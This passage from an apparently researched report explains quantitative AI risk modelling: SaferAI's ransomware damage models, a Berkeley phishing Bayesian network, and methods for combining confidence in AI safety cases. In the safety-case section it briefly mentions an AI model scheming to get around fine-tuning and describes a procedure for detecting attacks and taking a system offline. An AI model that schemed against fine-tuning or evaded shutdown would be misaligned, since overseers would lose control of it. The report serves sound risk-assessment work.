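| Getting in | 60% | 25–90% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Mapping the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Gathering data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keeping contact with the malware | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copying the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypting the files | 80% | 60–90% |

The most likely values multiply to 0.064. Murray and colleagues put the damage from a successful attack at about $0.8 million, of which $650,000 is the cost of recovery. The rest is the average ransom, counting the victims who refuse to pay. With ten criminal groups making 200 attempts each, the baseline is

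10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

Some of these inputs rest on very little data. Murray and colleagues found no usable figures on failed attacks, so they estimated the number of attempts in three ways. They got 150 a year from a group's working capacity, 350 from the number of successful attacks per criminal, and 400 from the steady income a group needs to stay motivated. They settled on 200, giving more weight to working capacity.

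The two higher figures assume that about 10 percent of attempts succeed. With the 6.4 percent success rate from the stage estimates, the figures would be about 550 and 625. Using either one would roughly triple the baseline damage.

Murray and colleagues also checked their result against a count of actual ransoms. Their ten groups, with ten members each, would collect about $20 million in ransoms a year. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in the trade earned at that rate, ransoms worldwide would come to about $600 million a year. The company Chainalysis counted $813 million in 2024. The agreement is encouraging, but half as many attempts with twice the success rate would have given the same total.

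SaferAI had a cybersecurity expert review each baseline. To test whether this review catches mistakes, SaferAI secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities in one model and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is a good result, but it comes from one reviewer, and the test could not reveal errors he shared with the model's builders.

### From benchmark scores to attack stages

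Next, experts estimate how each factor changes when attackers use AI. For most factors, nobody has measured this directly, so SaferAI asks experts to infer it from AI models' performance on two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. It has no reliable difficulty ranking, so the researchers had a language model rank the tasks in four ways and then merged the results.

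The model links each factor to only one benchmark. BountyBench informs the estimates for getting into a system, running code and gaining administrator rights, as well as the numbers of attackers and attempts. Cybench informs the other estimates, sometimes for weak reasons. For example, neither benchmark tests negotiation, but the model links the chance that a victim pays to Cybench because some of its tasks involve cryptography, and good encryption puts more pressure on the victim.

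A typical question asks the expert to suppose that a certain task is the hardest an AI system can solve. The system is assumed to solve that task and all easier ones more than 90% of the time, and to fail most of the time on anything harder. The expert then estimates how likely a criminal group is to gain administrator rights if it has full access to the system and is running its own code on a firm's network.

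The experts estimate each factor for five tasks of increasing difficulty. The ransomware model has ten factors to estimate, so each expert gives 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, and then revises them in a second round under the IDEA protocol.

To limit the work, the experts skip any stage with a baseline probability of at least 85 percent. In the ransomware model, this rule excludes mapping the network, gathering data, keeping contact with the malware and copying the data out. If AI made all four certain to succeed, the probability of a successful attack would rise by a factor of 1.7, so this shortcut could miss a sizeable effect.

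### One pass through the simulation

Software then fits a distribution to each answer. For a probability, it uses a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. For a count or a cost, it uses a PERT distribution, which is a beta distribution stretched between a lowest value a and a highest value b, with its peak at the most likely value m. The mean of a PERT distribution is

(a + 4m + b) / 6

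If an expert's distribution for attempts ranges from 50 to 700 and peaks at 200, its mean is 258. The mean is higher than 200 because the range extends further above the peak than below it.

The distributions are combined by Monte Carlo sampling, which means repeating a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each pass, the software picks one expert at random, draws one value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies them. Suppose it draws 14 groups, 150 attempts each and $1.1 million of damage per success. For the nine stages, in the order of the table, it draws 0.45, 0.70, 0.60, 0.85, 0.70, 0.90, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.80, which multiply to 0.058. The result of this pass is

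14 × 150 × 0.058 × $1.1 million = $134 million

The next pass might use another expert's distributions and draw 7 groups, 260 attempts per group, a 2.1 percent chance of success and $0.6 million of damage per successful attack, for a total of $23 million. Murray and colleagues ran 100,000 passes for the simulated experts' estimates and studied the spread of the totals.

Every value in a pass comes from the same expert, so the method multiplies each expert's values together before pooling the results across experts. This avoids the distortion caused by averaging each component across experts first.

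The range reflects the experts' uncertainty about average annual damage, not how much damage varies from year to year. If the experts knew every factor exactly, the range would shrink to a single number, although actual losses would still vary each year.

The simulation also shows why multiplying the most likely values can mislead. In one set of ransomware estimates, for attackers using the best AI of late 2025, the most likely values for the nine stages multiply to 11 percent, or to 3.7 percent if the victim's decision to pay counts as a tenth stage. In the simulation, the most likely value for the whole attack was 1.6 percent. A very low draw at any stage makes the product low, and high draws at other stages can't fully offset it because no probability exceeds 1.

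### What the experts and the simulated experts estimated

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. SaferAI estimates that such a study costs about $10,000 and takes eight weeks.

The nine experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks.

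Experts whose answers are far from the group's have a reason to give wide ranges, since they might be the ones who are wrong. Across the nine experts, the correlation between distance from the group average and width of the range averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.80, so some gave wider ranges when they were further from the group much more consistently than others.

Murray and colleagues covered the other scenarios with simulated experts, five personas running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that gave one round of estimates. They compared the simulated estimates with the human panel's on the ransomware scenario. The simulated probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 percent away. The simulated estimates of quantities were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70 percent.

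Such gaps compound when the factors are multiplied, and the human panel did expect a much larger increase in total damage from AI, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. A minority of very high values also skewed the panel's distribution so much that its mean was above the 75th percentile of the simulated totals.

The simulated experts' ransomware estimates, in expected damage per year, were:

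| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A system that solves both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

"Late 2025" here means a system that solves about 55 percent of Cybench and 12.5 percent of BountyBench. The top of that range is about 200 times the bottom.

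The baseline of $102 million is a product of most likely values, while the $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution, so their closeness does not show that AI made no difference. Multiplying the most likely values at all three levels gives about $100 million, $260 million and $590 million. Murray and colleagues warn that such products are statistically unsound, so these figures are useful only for showing that the simulated experts expected AI to increase the damage.

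Late-2025 AI raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine models and lowered it in two, espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the decrease seems to come from the experts' uncertainty ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. For example, if the baseline for a quantity peaks at 100 and runs from 20 to 700, its mean is 187. An estimator who keeps the peak at 100 but gives a range of 50 to 150 lowers the mean to 100. The modeled risk then falls 46 percent, although the most likely value is the same.

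The simulated experts also sometimes expected less help from an AI system that could solve a harder task, even though they were told it could solve all the easier ones too. One human expert checked all the simulated experts' estimates for implausible values. Murray and colleagues still advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and consider comparisons between factors and scenarios more useful.

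### Finding where the added risk comes from

Murray and colleagues divide an increase in damage among the factors using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint gain. The method switches the factors from their baseline values to their AI values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each factor's contribution across those orders.

When the increase in risk is measured in dollars, each factor's share depends on the order in which the factors change. Doubling the number of attackers adds $100 million to a total of $100 million, but $200 million if other factors have already raised the total to $200 million. On a logarithmic scale the order makes no difference, because multiplication becomes addition. Each factor's share is the logarithm of its own multiplier divided by the logarithm of the total's multiplier. If AI doubles the number of attackers, raises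 attempts by a quarter, raises the probability of success by 60 percent and leaves damage per success unchanged, the total rises fourfold, and the shares are 50, 16, 34 and 0 percent, respectively.

No single factor of the four was the main cause of the increase in all nine models, and attempts per attacker never had the largest share. The simulated experts expected the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure to limit attempts. The shares add up to 100 percent (ignoring minus signs where a factor fell), so they don't measure the size of the effect, and a factor could have a 90 percent share of a negligible change.

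In a second analysis, SaferAI looks for bottlenecks, the stages where attacks most often fail. It calculates each stage's share of the whole attack's improbability by dividing the logarithm of the stage's probability by the logarithm of the overall probability. With the most likely baseline values for ransomware, running malicious code accounts for 25 percent, getting in for 19 percent, spreading to other machines for 16 percent and gaining administrator rights for 13 percent.

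SaferAI ran this analysis on the human panel's scenario. At baseline, gaining administrator rights was a bigger bottleneck than spreading to other machines, but the order reversed with late-2025 AI. The most likely baseline values already give the reversed order, with 70 percent for administrator rights and 65 percent for spreading. The baseline result probably differs because the range for administrator rights goes down to 25 percent, which lowers the average. The two stages are so close that the reversal is weak evidence for moving a security budget from one to the other.

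Halving the attackers' chances at any stage, easy or hard, halves the expected damage, so the best stage to spend on defence depends on what that reduction costs and may not be the bottleneck. Bottlenecks are a better guide to where AI could help attackers. Making it certain that malicious code runs would double the expected damage, while making it certain that attackers can gather the data would add only 11 percent.

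### What the models leave out

The main factors are independent in the model, but in reality they affect one another. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the example that more people will probably try an attack if it is more likely to succeed. SaferAI could link the factors with statistical tools called copulas, but experts would then also have to estimate the strength of each link.

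The models assume that defences stay the same while attackers adopt AI. Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, but this assumption becomes less realistic over longer periods. The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system. If its safeguards worked some of the time, the formula would need another factor for the chance of getting past them.

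The two benchmarks are only rough guides to what attackers can do. Neither covers social engineering (manipulating people), yet phishing showed the largest increase from late-2025 AI. The simulated experts based that estimate on what they knew about AI and personalised email, so the benchmark score contributed little. Scores also stop rising once a system solves every task, so the model can't distinguish that system from a more capable one.

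The method also handles rare, enormous losses poorly, because the experts give ranges for average values and people find it hard to judge intuitively how much a very unlikely disaster adds to an average. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such losses separately. Adding up the nine scenarios would also not give the total cyber risk from AI, since each covers a narrow type of attack.

SaferAI has not yet tested its models against data on real incidents. Such a test could reveal errors, for example if a model predicted a tenfold increase in damage but consistent records showed no increase. SaferAI has since started applying the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It also plans to add better evidence to the cyber models, including incident records and results from simulated networks.

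### The Berkeley phishing network

In January 2026, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published a different design in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. SaferAI's models estimate damage in dollars, whereas the Berkeley Bayesian network is supposed to show whether AI has made a risk intolerable. AI companies' safety policies tend to leave the word "intolerable" vague.

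The example threshold concerns AI that changes attackers' methods so much that defenders can't keep up, or that causes a rapid or dramatic shift in the threat. The paper divides this into six areas, including finding vulnerabilities, stealing passwords and social engineering, and develops a network only for phishing, which is a part of social engineering. Some nodes in this network describe the attack, such as how well the AI writes, how credible the message is and who sends it. Others describe the defence, such as how well email filters work and how quickly defenders adapt. The final node represents whether an employee opens a malicious email.

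The probabilities would come from tests of AI systems, attempts to get past their safeguards, records of real attacks, studies of how employees behave, and expert judgment. The paper proposes treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a set of observations, with more observations for a more confident expert. For example, an expert's estimate that 30 percent of employees will click on a certain type of message might count as 20 observations, 6 of them clicks. If 50 out of 100 employees then click in a trial, the combined estimate is (6 + 50)/(20 + 100), or 47 percent.

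The paper also reviews evidence that could inform the nodes. In one experiment, 54 percent of recipients clicked when a fully automated system researched them and sent phishing messages. The rate was the same for human experts' messages and 12 percent for traditional ones. The same researchers found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could detect 97 percent of phishing messages with no false alarms.

A small network with partly invented numbers shows how such findings would combine. Suppose half of all phishing messages are AI-written and persuade 54 percent of the people who see them to click, while the others persuade 12 percent. Filters stop 60 percent of the AI-written messages and 80 percent of the others. The probability that a phishing message gets a click is then

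0.5 × 0.4 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.12

If the filters improve and stop 97 percent of the AI-written messages, the probability falls to 0.02. Analysts can also use the network to infer causes from effects. With the original filters, a message that got a click has a probability of 0.108/0.12, or 90 percent, of being AI-written. Analysts can't use SaferAI's network to answer such questions about its attack stages, because the experts condition each stage only on the one before.

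To turn such a network into a threshold, the Berkeley researchers would add a node with states such as low, medium, high and intolerable, and use the network to calculate the probability of each. Someone would still have to decide where "intolerable" begins and how probable that state must be before a company delays or restricts a release. The researchers set neither number and treat the definition of intolerable risk as a question for society.

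A threshold in dollars raises a similar problem. If a regulator set the limit for small-firm ransomware at $1 billion a year, the most likely value of the simulated experts' estimate for late-2025 AI, $103 million, would be under the limit, but the 95th percentile, $1.75 billion, would be over it. The rule would therefore have to state which of the two values to compare with the limit.

The Berkeley network is an illustration, and nobody has used it to assess a real AI system. The paper acknowledges that there is no standard method for converting a test result into a probability. That conversion is also the weakest step in SaferAI's approach. The paper also warns that security companies' reports may exaggerate threats to sell products, and that a network goes out of date unless someone keeps updating its numbers and structure.

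### Should experts estimate the total instead?

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether SaferAI's experts should judge individual attack stages. In an online discussion of the method, he guessed that the estimates would be more accurate if the experts learned what an AI system can do and then judged the annual damage directly. He supports asking them to explain their reasoning, with explicit models if they like, because this makes an estimate easier to audit, but he objects to having a fixed formula produce the final number.

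Roger's main reason is that the formula omits factors that could change the answer completely. Profitable attacks attract more attackers, and heavy losses push firms to improve their security. The easiest targets run out, governments may intervene, and defenders can use the same AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems. An expert who estimates the total can take all of this into account, at least roughly.

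These omissions bias the estimate in different directions. If AI doubles the probability that an attack succeeds, the model's damage estimate doubles. But if higher profits also double the number of attackers, the actual damage quadruples. If firms then improve their defences enough to cut the success rate by three quarters, the damage returns to its original level.

Jakub Kryś, one of the researchers behind the SaferAI models, agreed that being static is probably their biggest drawback, but doubted that direct estimates would handle these effects any better. Experts had told his team that narrower questions were easier to reason about. Even on narrow questions, they often disagreed about what was being asked, and he worried that experts asked for a total would each imagine a different scenario. SaferAI also wants to know which factor the risk comes from, so that it can advise on defences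 and on which benchmarks to build, and a total wouldn't show this.

Kryś added that experts reach agreement more easily on narrow questions. Roger thought this was a bad reason to prefer them. He argued that if experts agree on every component but not on the total, they must disagree about how the components combine, and a formula chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement. Kryś replied that they might disagree about the total only because they had different scenarios in mind. But he conceded that letting experts interpret the scenario for themselves might average out their different assumptions, as in the wisdom of crowds, and that he had no good argument against this.

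Both explanations are plausible, and a fairly simple study could help tell them apart. Experts would read the same detailed scenario and estimate the total before seeing the product of their component judgments. If the totals still differed widely while the components agreed, Roger's explanation would look better, because the shared scenario would have removed most of the misunderstandings.

That study would not show which method is more accurate, but ransomware is one of the few AI-related risks where researchers could find out. Attacks happen every year, and companies such as Chainalysis publish estimates of the ransoms paid. Two groups of experts could forecast next year's payments, one directly and one through the model, and researchers could then compare both forecasts with the published estimates. Kryś acknowledged that SaferAI has not compared the two approaches because it lacked the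 time and the money to pay the experts. SaferAI hopes to use both in future and to adjust the detailed model where its results differ from the direct estimates.

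## Combining confidence across the claims of an AI safety case

SaferAI's models estimate how much damage AI-assisted attacks will cause, whereas a safety case is an argument that harm will stay within an acceptable limit. An assessor can put a probability on whether that argument holds. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare this to a weather forecast. If a forecaster's predictions of sun come true 19 times out of 20, the claim is that it will be sunny, and that claim deserves 95 percent confidence.

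Confidence matters most when the claimed risk is tiny. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give this formula:

overall risk = confidence × risk if the argument is right + (1 − confidence) × risk if it is wrong

RobotCorp's target for its coding agent was a probability of harm below 1 in 20,000. Suppose an assessor is 95 percent confident in the argument and thinks the risk would be 1 in 100 if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0.00005 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00055, or about 1 in 1,800, and about 90 percent of it comes from the 5 percent chance that the argument is wrong.

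### How Assurance 2.0 works

Robin Bloomfield (City St George's, University of London) and John Rushby (the research institute SRI) developed Assurance 2.0, a strict method for writing and checking safety cases. Writers keep splitting the top claim until they reach leaf claims that rest directly on evidence. A step in the argument can have a side-claim, a condition that must be true for the step to be valid. If the writers split a claim by hazard, for example, the side-claim is that they have found all the hazards.

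Assessors check that each parent claim follows logically from its subclaims and side-claim. They also look for defeaters and decide whether the remaining doubts are tolerable. They estimate probabilities last, and only for an argument that has passed the logical check.

Bloomfield and Rushby explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) that testing alone can't provide the confidence that critical systems need. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the chance of another n hours without failure is only about 50 percent. Showing that an aircraft system fails critically less than once in a billion hours would take about 115,000 years of testing. The argument in the safety case therefore has to give the assessor confidence before testing. If the assessor is already 95 percent confident that the system has no critical faults, then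 after n hours without failure, another 10n are likely to pass without one.

At each leaf, the assessor estimates P(C|E), the probability of claim C given evidence E. This probability can be high just because the claim was already likely without the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore also ask for a likelihood ratio, as Edwards did. The assessor uses the ratio to help decide whether to accept the evidence, but only P(C|E) enters the calculation.

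### Seven days to take a system offline

Barrett and colleagues tried Assurance 2.0 on an argument that an AI system is unable to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. Nobody can test a system for types of attack that don't exist yet, so part of the argument relies on a quick reaction. It claims that the company will detect any new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. Three subclaims support this:

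- *Detection.* Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
- *Revision.* Staff update the safety case within five days of the detection.
- *Removal.* The company takes the system offline within one day of the safety case's top claim becoming false.

The side-claim is that these stages follow one another without delay. Each subclaim also has a side-claim about its evidence, for instance that a test of the shutdown procedure was realistic. The assessor therefore needs seven probabilities. Barrett and colleagues invented them for illustration:

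| Subclaim | Probability given the evidence | Side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revision | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Removal | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

The seventh, for the absence of delays, is 0.8.

At the time of this work, Assurance 2.0 offered two combining rules. The product rule multiplies the confidences in all the claims, which here gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8 = 0.17. The sum-of-doubts rule subtracts the total doubt from 1, where the doubt in each claim is 1 minus the confidence in it. Here the seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the result is below zero and the rule guarantees no confidence.

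Only the product rule assumes that the claims are independent. The sum of doubts gives the lower Fréchet bound, which holds however the claims depend on each other. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly say that both rules assume independence.

How good would the seven parts have to be for 95 percent confidence in the seven-day claim? If all seven have the same probability p, the product rule requires

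p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.95^(1/7) = 0.9927

and the sum of doubts requires

1 − 7 × (1 − p) = 0.95, so p = 1 − 0.05/7 = 0.9929

Both come to about 99.3 percent. The rules nearly agree because they differ only in how they count cases where two parts fail together, which are rare when each doubt is small. With a hundred parts, each part would need about 99.95 percent confidence.

Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach 99.3 percent confidence in claims such as removal, which is a forecast of what executives will do when a shutdown costs them money. They also point out that both rules penalise thoroughness, because every added claim that isn't certain lowers the overall confidence.

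The rules are more useful for deciding what to work on. Barrett and colleagues consider two defeaters. The first is that past attacks have gone unnoticed for weeks. Refuting it would raise the first probability in the table from 0.6 to 0.85 and the total from 0.17 to 0.25. The second is that managers under pressure might ignore the shutdown procedure. Refuting it would raise another probability from 0.8 to 0.9 and the total from 0.17 to 0.20. Under the product rule, the first refutation multiplies the total by 1.42 and the second by 1.125, whatever the other five probabilities are, so the comparison is more reliable than either total.

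They then rank defeaters by adding the probability that the defeater is correct to the gain in confidence from refuting it, and dividing the sum by the effort of investigating it. With invented inputs, the first defeater scores (0.75 + 0.08)/0.6 = 1.38 and the second (0.65 + 0.03)/0.8 = 0.85. Without the gains, the scores would be 1.25 and 0.81, so the confidence calculation hardly affects the ranking unless the team gives it more weight.

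### Fifty simulated experts

A real assessment would need real judgments instead of the invented ones. Barrett and colleagues propose getting them from a simulated Delphi panel, and built one from 50 instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing 40 roles, such as macroeconomist and policy analyst. The panel answered each question in up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final estimate was a weighted average that gave more weight to experts whose answers changed least between rounds, whether or not those answers were right.

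The test used 100 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. All appeared after December 1, 2023, and the model's training data ended in October 2023. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the Metaculus forecasters and was better calibrated on these questions. Barrett and colleagues note that the comparison favoured Metaculus, because its forecasters could follow the news until each question closed.

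But good calibration doesn't require much insight. If 40 percent of the questions resolve as yes, someone who answers 40 percent every time is perfectly calibrated, even though they can't tell which questions are more likely to resolve as yes. The panel also tended to be wrong more often when its members disagreed. That would make disagreement a useful warning sign, but the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

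Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely it was that each of eight defeaters to the cyber safety case would be upheld.

| Defeater | Probability |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Combined test scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have reasons not to shut the system down | 67% |
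| Evaluators under pressure choose biased tasks | 66% |
| Developers can't see how others enhance the model | 62% |
| The model schemes and gets around fine-tuning | 19% |

They ran the whole procedure ten times, and the standard deviation across runs was between 4 and 7 points for every defeater. They count this consistency as a strength, since human assessors can differ widely. It shows that the estimates aren't accidents of random sampling, but the estimates could still share a bias because all 50 experts run on the same model.

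The estimates are also suspiciously similar. Seven very different doubts all received estimates between 62 and 73 percent, and many of the differences between them are smaller than the variation between runs. The panel clearly separated scheming from the other doubts but hardly ranked the rest. A better test would use defeaters from older safety cases, where investigators have since learned which doubts were correct.

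### Four ways for subclaims to support a claim

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the product and the sum of doubts for general use. Both methods give very low figures near the top of a large argument and are largely unaffected by how the argument works. Their new method starts with what the subclaims contribute to their parent claim. They picture all the doubts about the parent as an area, and each subclaim removes part of it. The rule for combining confidence depends on how those parts overlap.

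In a *diversity* case, subclaims offer different kinds of support for the same parent claim. Suppose that claim is that a program contains no unreachable code, which never runs in normal use but could do damage if a fault triggered it. Testing gives 95 percent confidence in this, and static analysis, which examines the program without running it, gives 90 percent. If the two methods fail independently, the doubts multiply to 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, and confidence rises to 99.5 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a specific theory of how the two kinds of evidence combine, but an assessor could also model the dependence between them in a Bayesian network, as Littlewood and Wright did for testing and formal verification.

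They put the independence assumption into a side-claim. If the assessor is 90 percent confident in it, the rule gives 0.995 × 0.9, or about 90 percent. That is less than the 95 percent from testing alone, so the extra evidence seems to have made the claim less credible. The rule is wrong to give no credit when the side-claim is false, because the tests still support the claim at 95 percent even if static analysis adds nothing. The law of total probability includes that support and gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99 percent.

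In a *partition*, each subclaim covers a separate part of the problem, such as one hazard or one set of operating conditions. The rule is an average, weighted by how much of the risk lies in each part. Bloomfield and Rushby's example gives 60 percent of the risk to one hazard, 30 percent to another and 10 percent to everything else, with confidence of 90, 95 and 80 percent:

0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.905

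An assessor can easily misuse this rule. Suppose they are 90 percent sure that a model can't help with serious cyberattacks and 80 percent sure that it can't help make bioweapons. Their confidence that it can do neither is at most 80 percent, but an equal-weight average gives 85 percent. The average is correct only if each figure is the share of doubt about that hazard that the evidence has removed. If the figures in the example above are read this way, the first hazard leaves a doubt of 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06, the second 0.015 and the rest 0.02. These add up to 0.095, so the partition rule is another form of the sum of doubts.

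In *containment*, one subclaim removes only doubts that another already removes. The weaker subclaim adds nothing, so the parent claim gets the confidence of the stronger one. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for such arguments, but the rule gives a cautious figure for a diversity argument when nobody can justify assuming independence.

The last case is *cumulative*. The subclaims are successive stages, all of which have to succeed, and the chain rule applies.

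Bloomfield and Rushby compare the rules on three subclaims with confidence 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. For the chain, they assume that the second subclaim has probability 0.89 if the first is true, and that the third has probability 0.95 if the first two are true.

| Rule | Calculation | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 0.55 |
| Product | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 0.612 |
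| Cumulative | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Partition, equal weights | (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80)/3 | 0.85 |
| Partition, weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.80 | 0.865 |
| Containment | highest of the three | 0.90 |
| Diversity | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 0.997 |

The doubt in the parent claim is 45 percent under the first rule and 0.3 percent under the last, a factor of 150. The assessor's choice of rule can therefore matter far more than errors in the three judgments. A writer who wants to report high confidence has a reason to call the subclaims diverse. A reviewer can check whether they are by asking if the argument would still support the parent claim with one subclaim false. If it would not, the subclaims are stages in a chain or parts that all have to hold, and multiplying the doubts is wrong.

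#### Is the product exact for the seven-day claim?

Bloomfield and Rushby return to Barrett and colleagues' fragment and treat it as cumulative. Revision can begin only after detection, and removal depends on both. They read 0.48, 0.81 and 0.56 as the conditional probabilities that the chain rule needs, so the product is

0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 = 0.218

or about 22 percent. On their account, this is the same calculation as before but is now exact, where the old product rule could only approximate by assuming independence. They leave out the side-claim about delays. Their own method would include it, which brings the result back to 17 percent.

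The classification is right, since the revision deadline starts at detection, but the product is exact only if the judgments are conditional. The 0.56 for removal would have to be the probability that the company meets the last deadline given that it has met the first two. Barrett and colleagues note that the same budget, staff and research may support all three stages. A company that has met two deadlines is probably well organised, so it is more likely than average to meet the third. If an assessor judged removal on its own, the product would then be too low.

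The product is also the probability of meeting all three deadlines, while the parent claim is only that the system goes offline within seven days. If detection takes two days, revision three and removal one, the first subclaim is false but the system is offline after six days. The 22 percent is therefore a lower bound on the probability of the parent claim, even if every conditional judgment is accurate.

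### A Bayesian network for test results

For subclaims with more complicated dependence, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network. Their example is a program that has passed its tests. How much a pass means depends on the test oracle, which decides whether each output is correct. The program and the oracle both come from the same written specification, so a mistake in the specification can make the program faulty and also cause the oracle to accept its wrong outputs.

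They give the specification a 99 percent chance of being correct. The program is then correct with probability 99 percent, or 50 percent if the specification is wrong. The oracle is also much more likely to be correct if the specification is. The chance of passing the tests depends on both:

| | Correct oracle | Bad oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 100% | 50% |
| Incorrect program | 5% | 30% |

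They report that a correct program passes 98.5 percent of the time and an incorrect one 33 percent. A program that passes is correct with probability 99.5 percent, and one that fails still has a 59 percent chance of being correct. The tests are weak, and the network shows that the oracle is part of the reason. If the developers test the program only after checking that the specification is clear enough to test against, the pass rate for incorrect programs falls to 13 percent.

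However, some of these results don't follow from the printed probabilities, which imply that an incorrect program passes about 14 percent of the time, not 33, and about 8 percent after the extra check, not 13. The published results follow if an incorrect program has an 86 percent chance of passing with a bad oracle, instead of 30 percent, so the software probably contained a different number from the printed table. Bloomfield and Rushby say that they made up the inputs, and the slip doesn't undermine the method. But it shows the value of publishing every input, because the 33 percent looks plausible and only someone who repeats the calculation would notice the problem.

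A network also takes more work than the other rules, because nobody can derive it automatically from the safety case. The argument shows which claims support which, but it doesn't show that the program and the oracle share a source of error, so someone has to notice that and add an arrow for it.

### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

In 2016, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA's Langley Research Center examined twelve methods for quantifying confidence in safety arguments. Five used Bayesian networks and one used weighted averages. The other six used Dempster–Shafer theory or similar approaches, which let an assessor leave some belief uncommitted instead of dividing it all between true and false. Graydon and Holloway altered examples that the methods' inventors had published and got implausible results from every method. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their new rules avoid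 these problems.

One counterexample has 19 subclaims with 95 percent confidence and a twentieth with 5 percent. Their average is 90.5 percent, which hides the weak subclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that no assessor would have accepted the twentieth subclaim as true, so the argument would have failed the logical check before anyone calculated a probability.

This works for extreme cases but not for moderate ones. If 19 subclaims have 99 percent confidence and one has 70 percent, the average is 97.6 percent, but if the parent claim needs all 20, its probability can't exceed 70 percent. The reply depends on how much confidence assessors require before accepting a subclaim, and Bloomfield and Rushby include a detection subclaim with 48 percent confidence in their calculation. The individual probabilities do help assessors find weak subclaims they would otherwise have accepted, as Bloomfield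 and Rushby say, but the average hides those weak subclaims.

Graydon and Holloway also show that the result can depend on how finely someone divides the argument. Two subclaims at 95 and 50 percent average 72.5 percent. Splitting the first into ten smaller ones, each at 95 percent, raises the average to 90.9 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because a test campaign cut into ten parts would give less confidence in each part. Their own weighted rule is a better answer to the objection. If the first subclaim covers half the risk, its ten parts together still cover half, and the result stays at 72.5 percent. The objection still holds for the equal-weight average.

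Bloomfield and Rushby reply best to the third counterexample, in which a system is safe if its developers have eliminated every hazard on a list. When confidence that the list was complete fell from 85 percent to 0.01 percent, confidence in safety under one of the twelve methods fell only from 89.5 percent to 86.4 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby treat completeness as a side-claim and multiply by the confidence in it, which gives 76.5 percent in the first case and almost zero in the second.

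According to Barrett and colleagues, Graydon and Holloway also found that inventors of such methods usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them in experiments or against past cases. Bloomfield and Rushby support their new rules with examples too. Avoiding known counterexamples is worthwhile, but it doesn't show that claims given 90 percent confidence are true nine times out of ten.

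### The case for words

Many people who write and review safety cases don't want to quantify confidence in them. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners. According to Barrett and colleagues' summary, 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods, five had no clear opinion and one was positive. The sceptics doubted that anyone could reduce a nuanced argument to a number or trust the result. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could supply useful inputs.

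Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that numbers can sharpen judgment or suppress it, depending on how people use them. In one of their two examples, the phrase "fair chance" contributed to the failure of the Bay of Pigs invasion because officials understood it in different ways. In the other, numbers did harm before the Challenger disaster, when managers relied on calculated risks while engineers worried about seals in cold weather.

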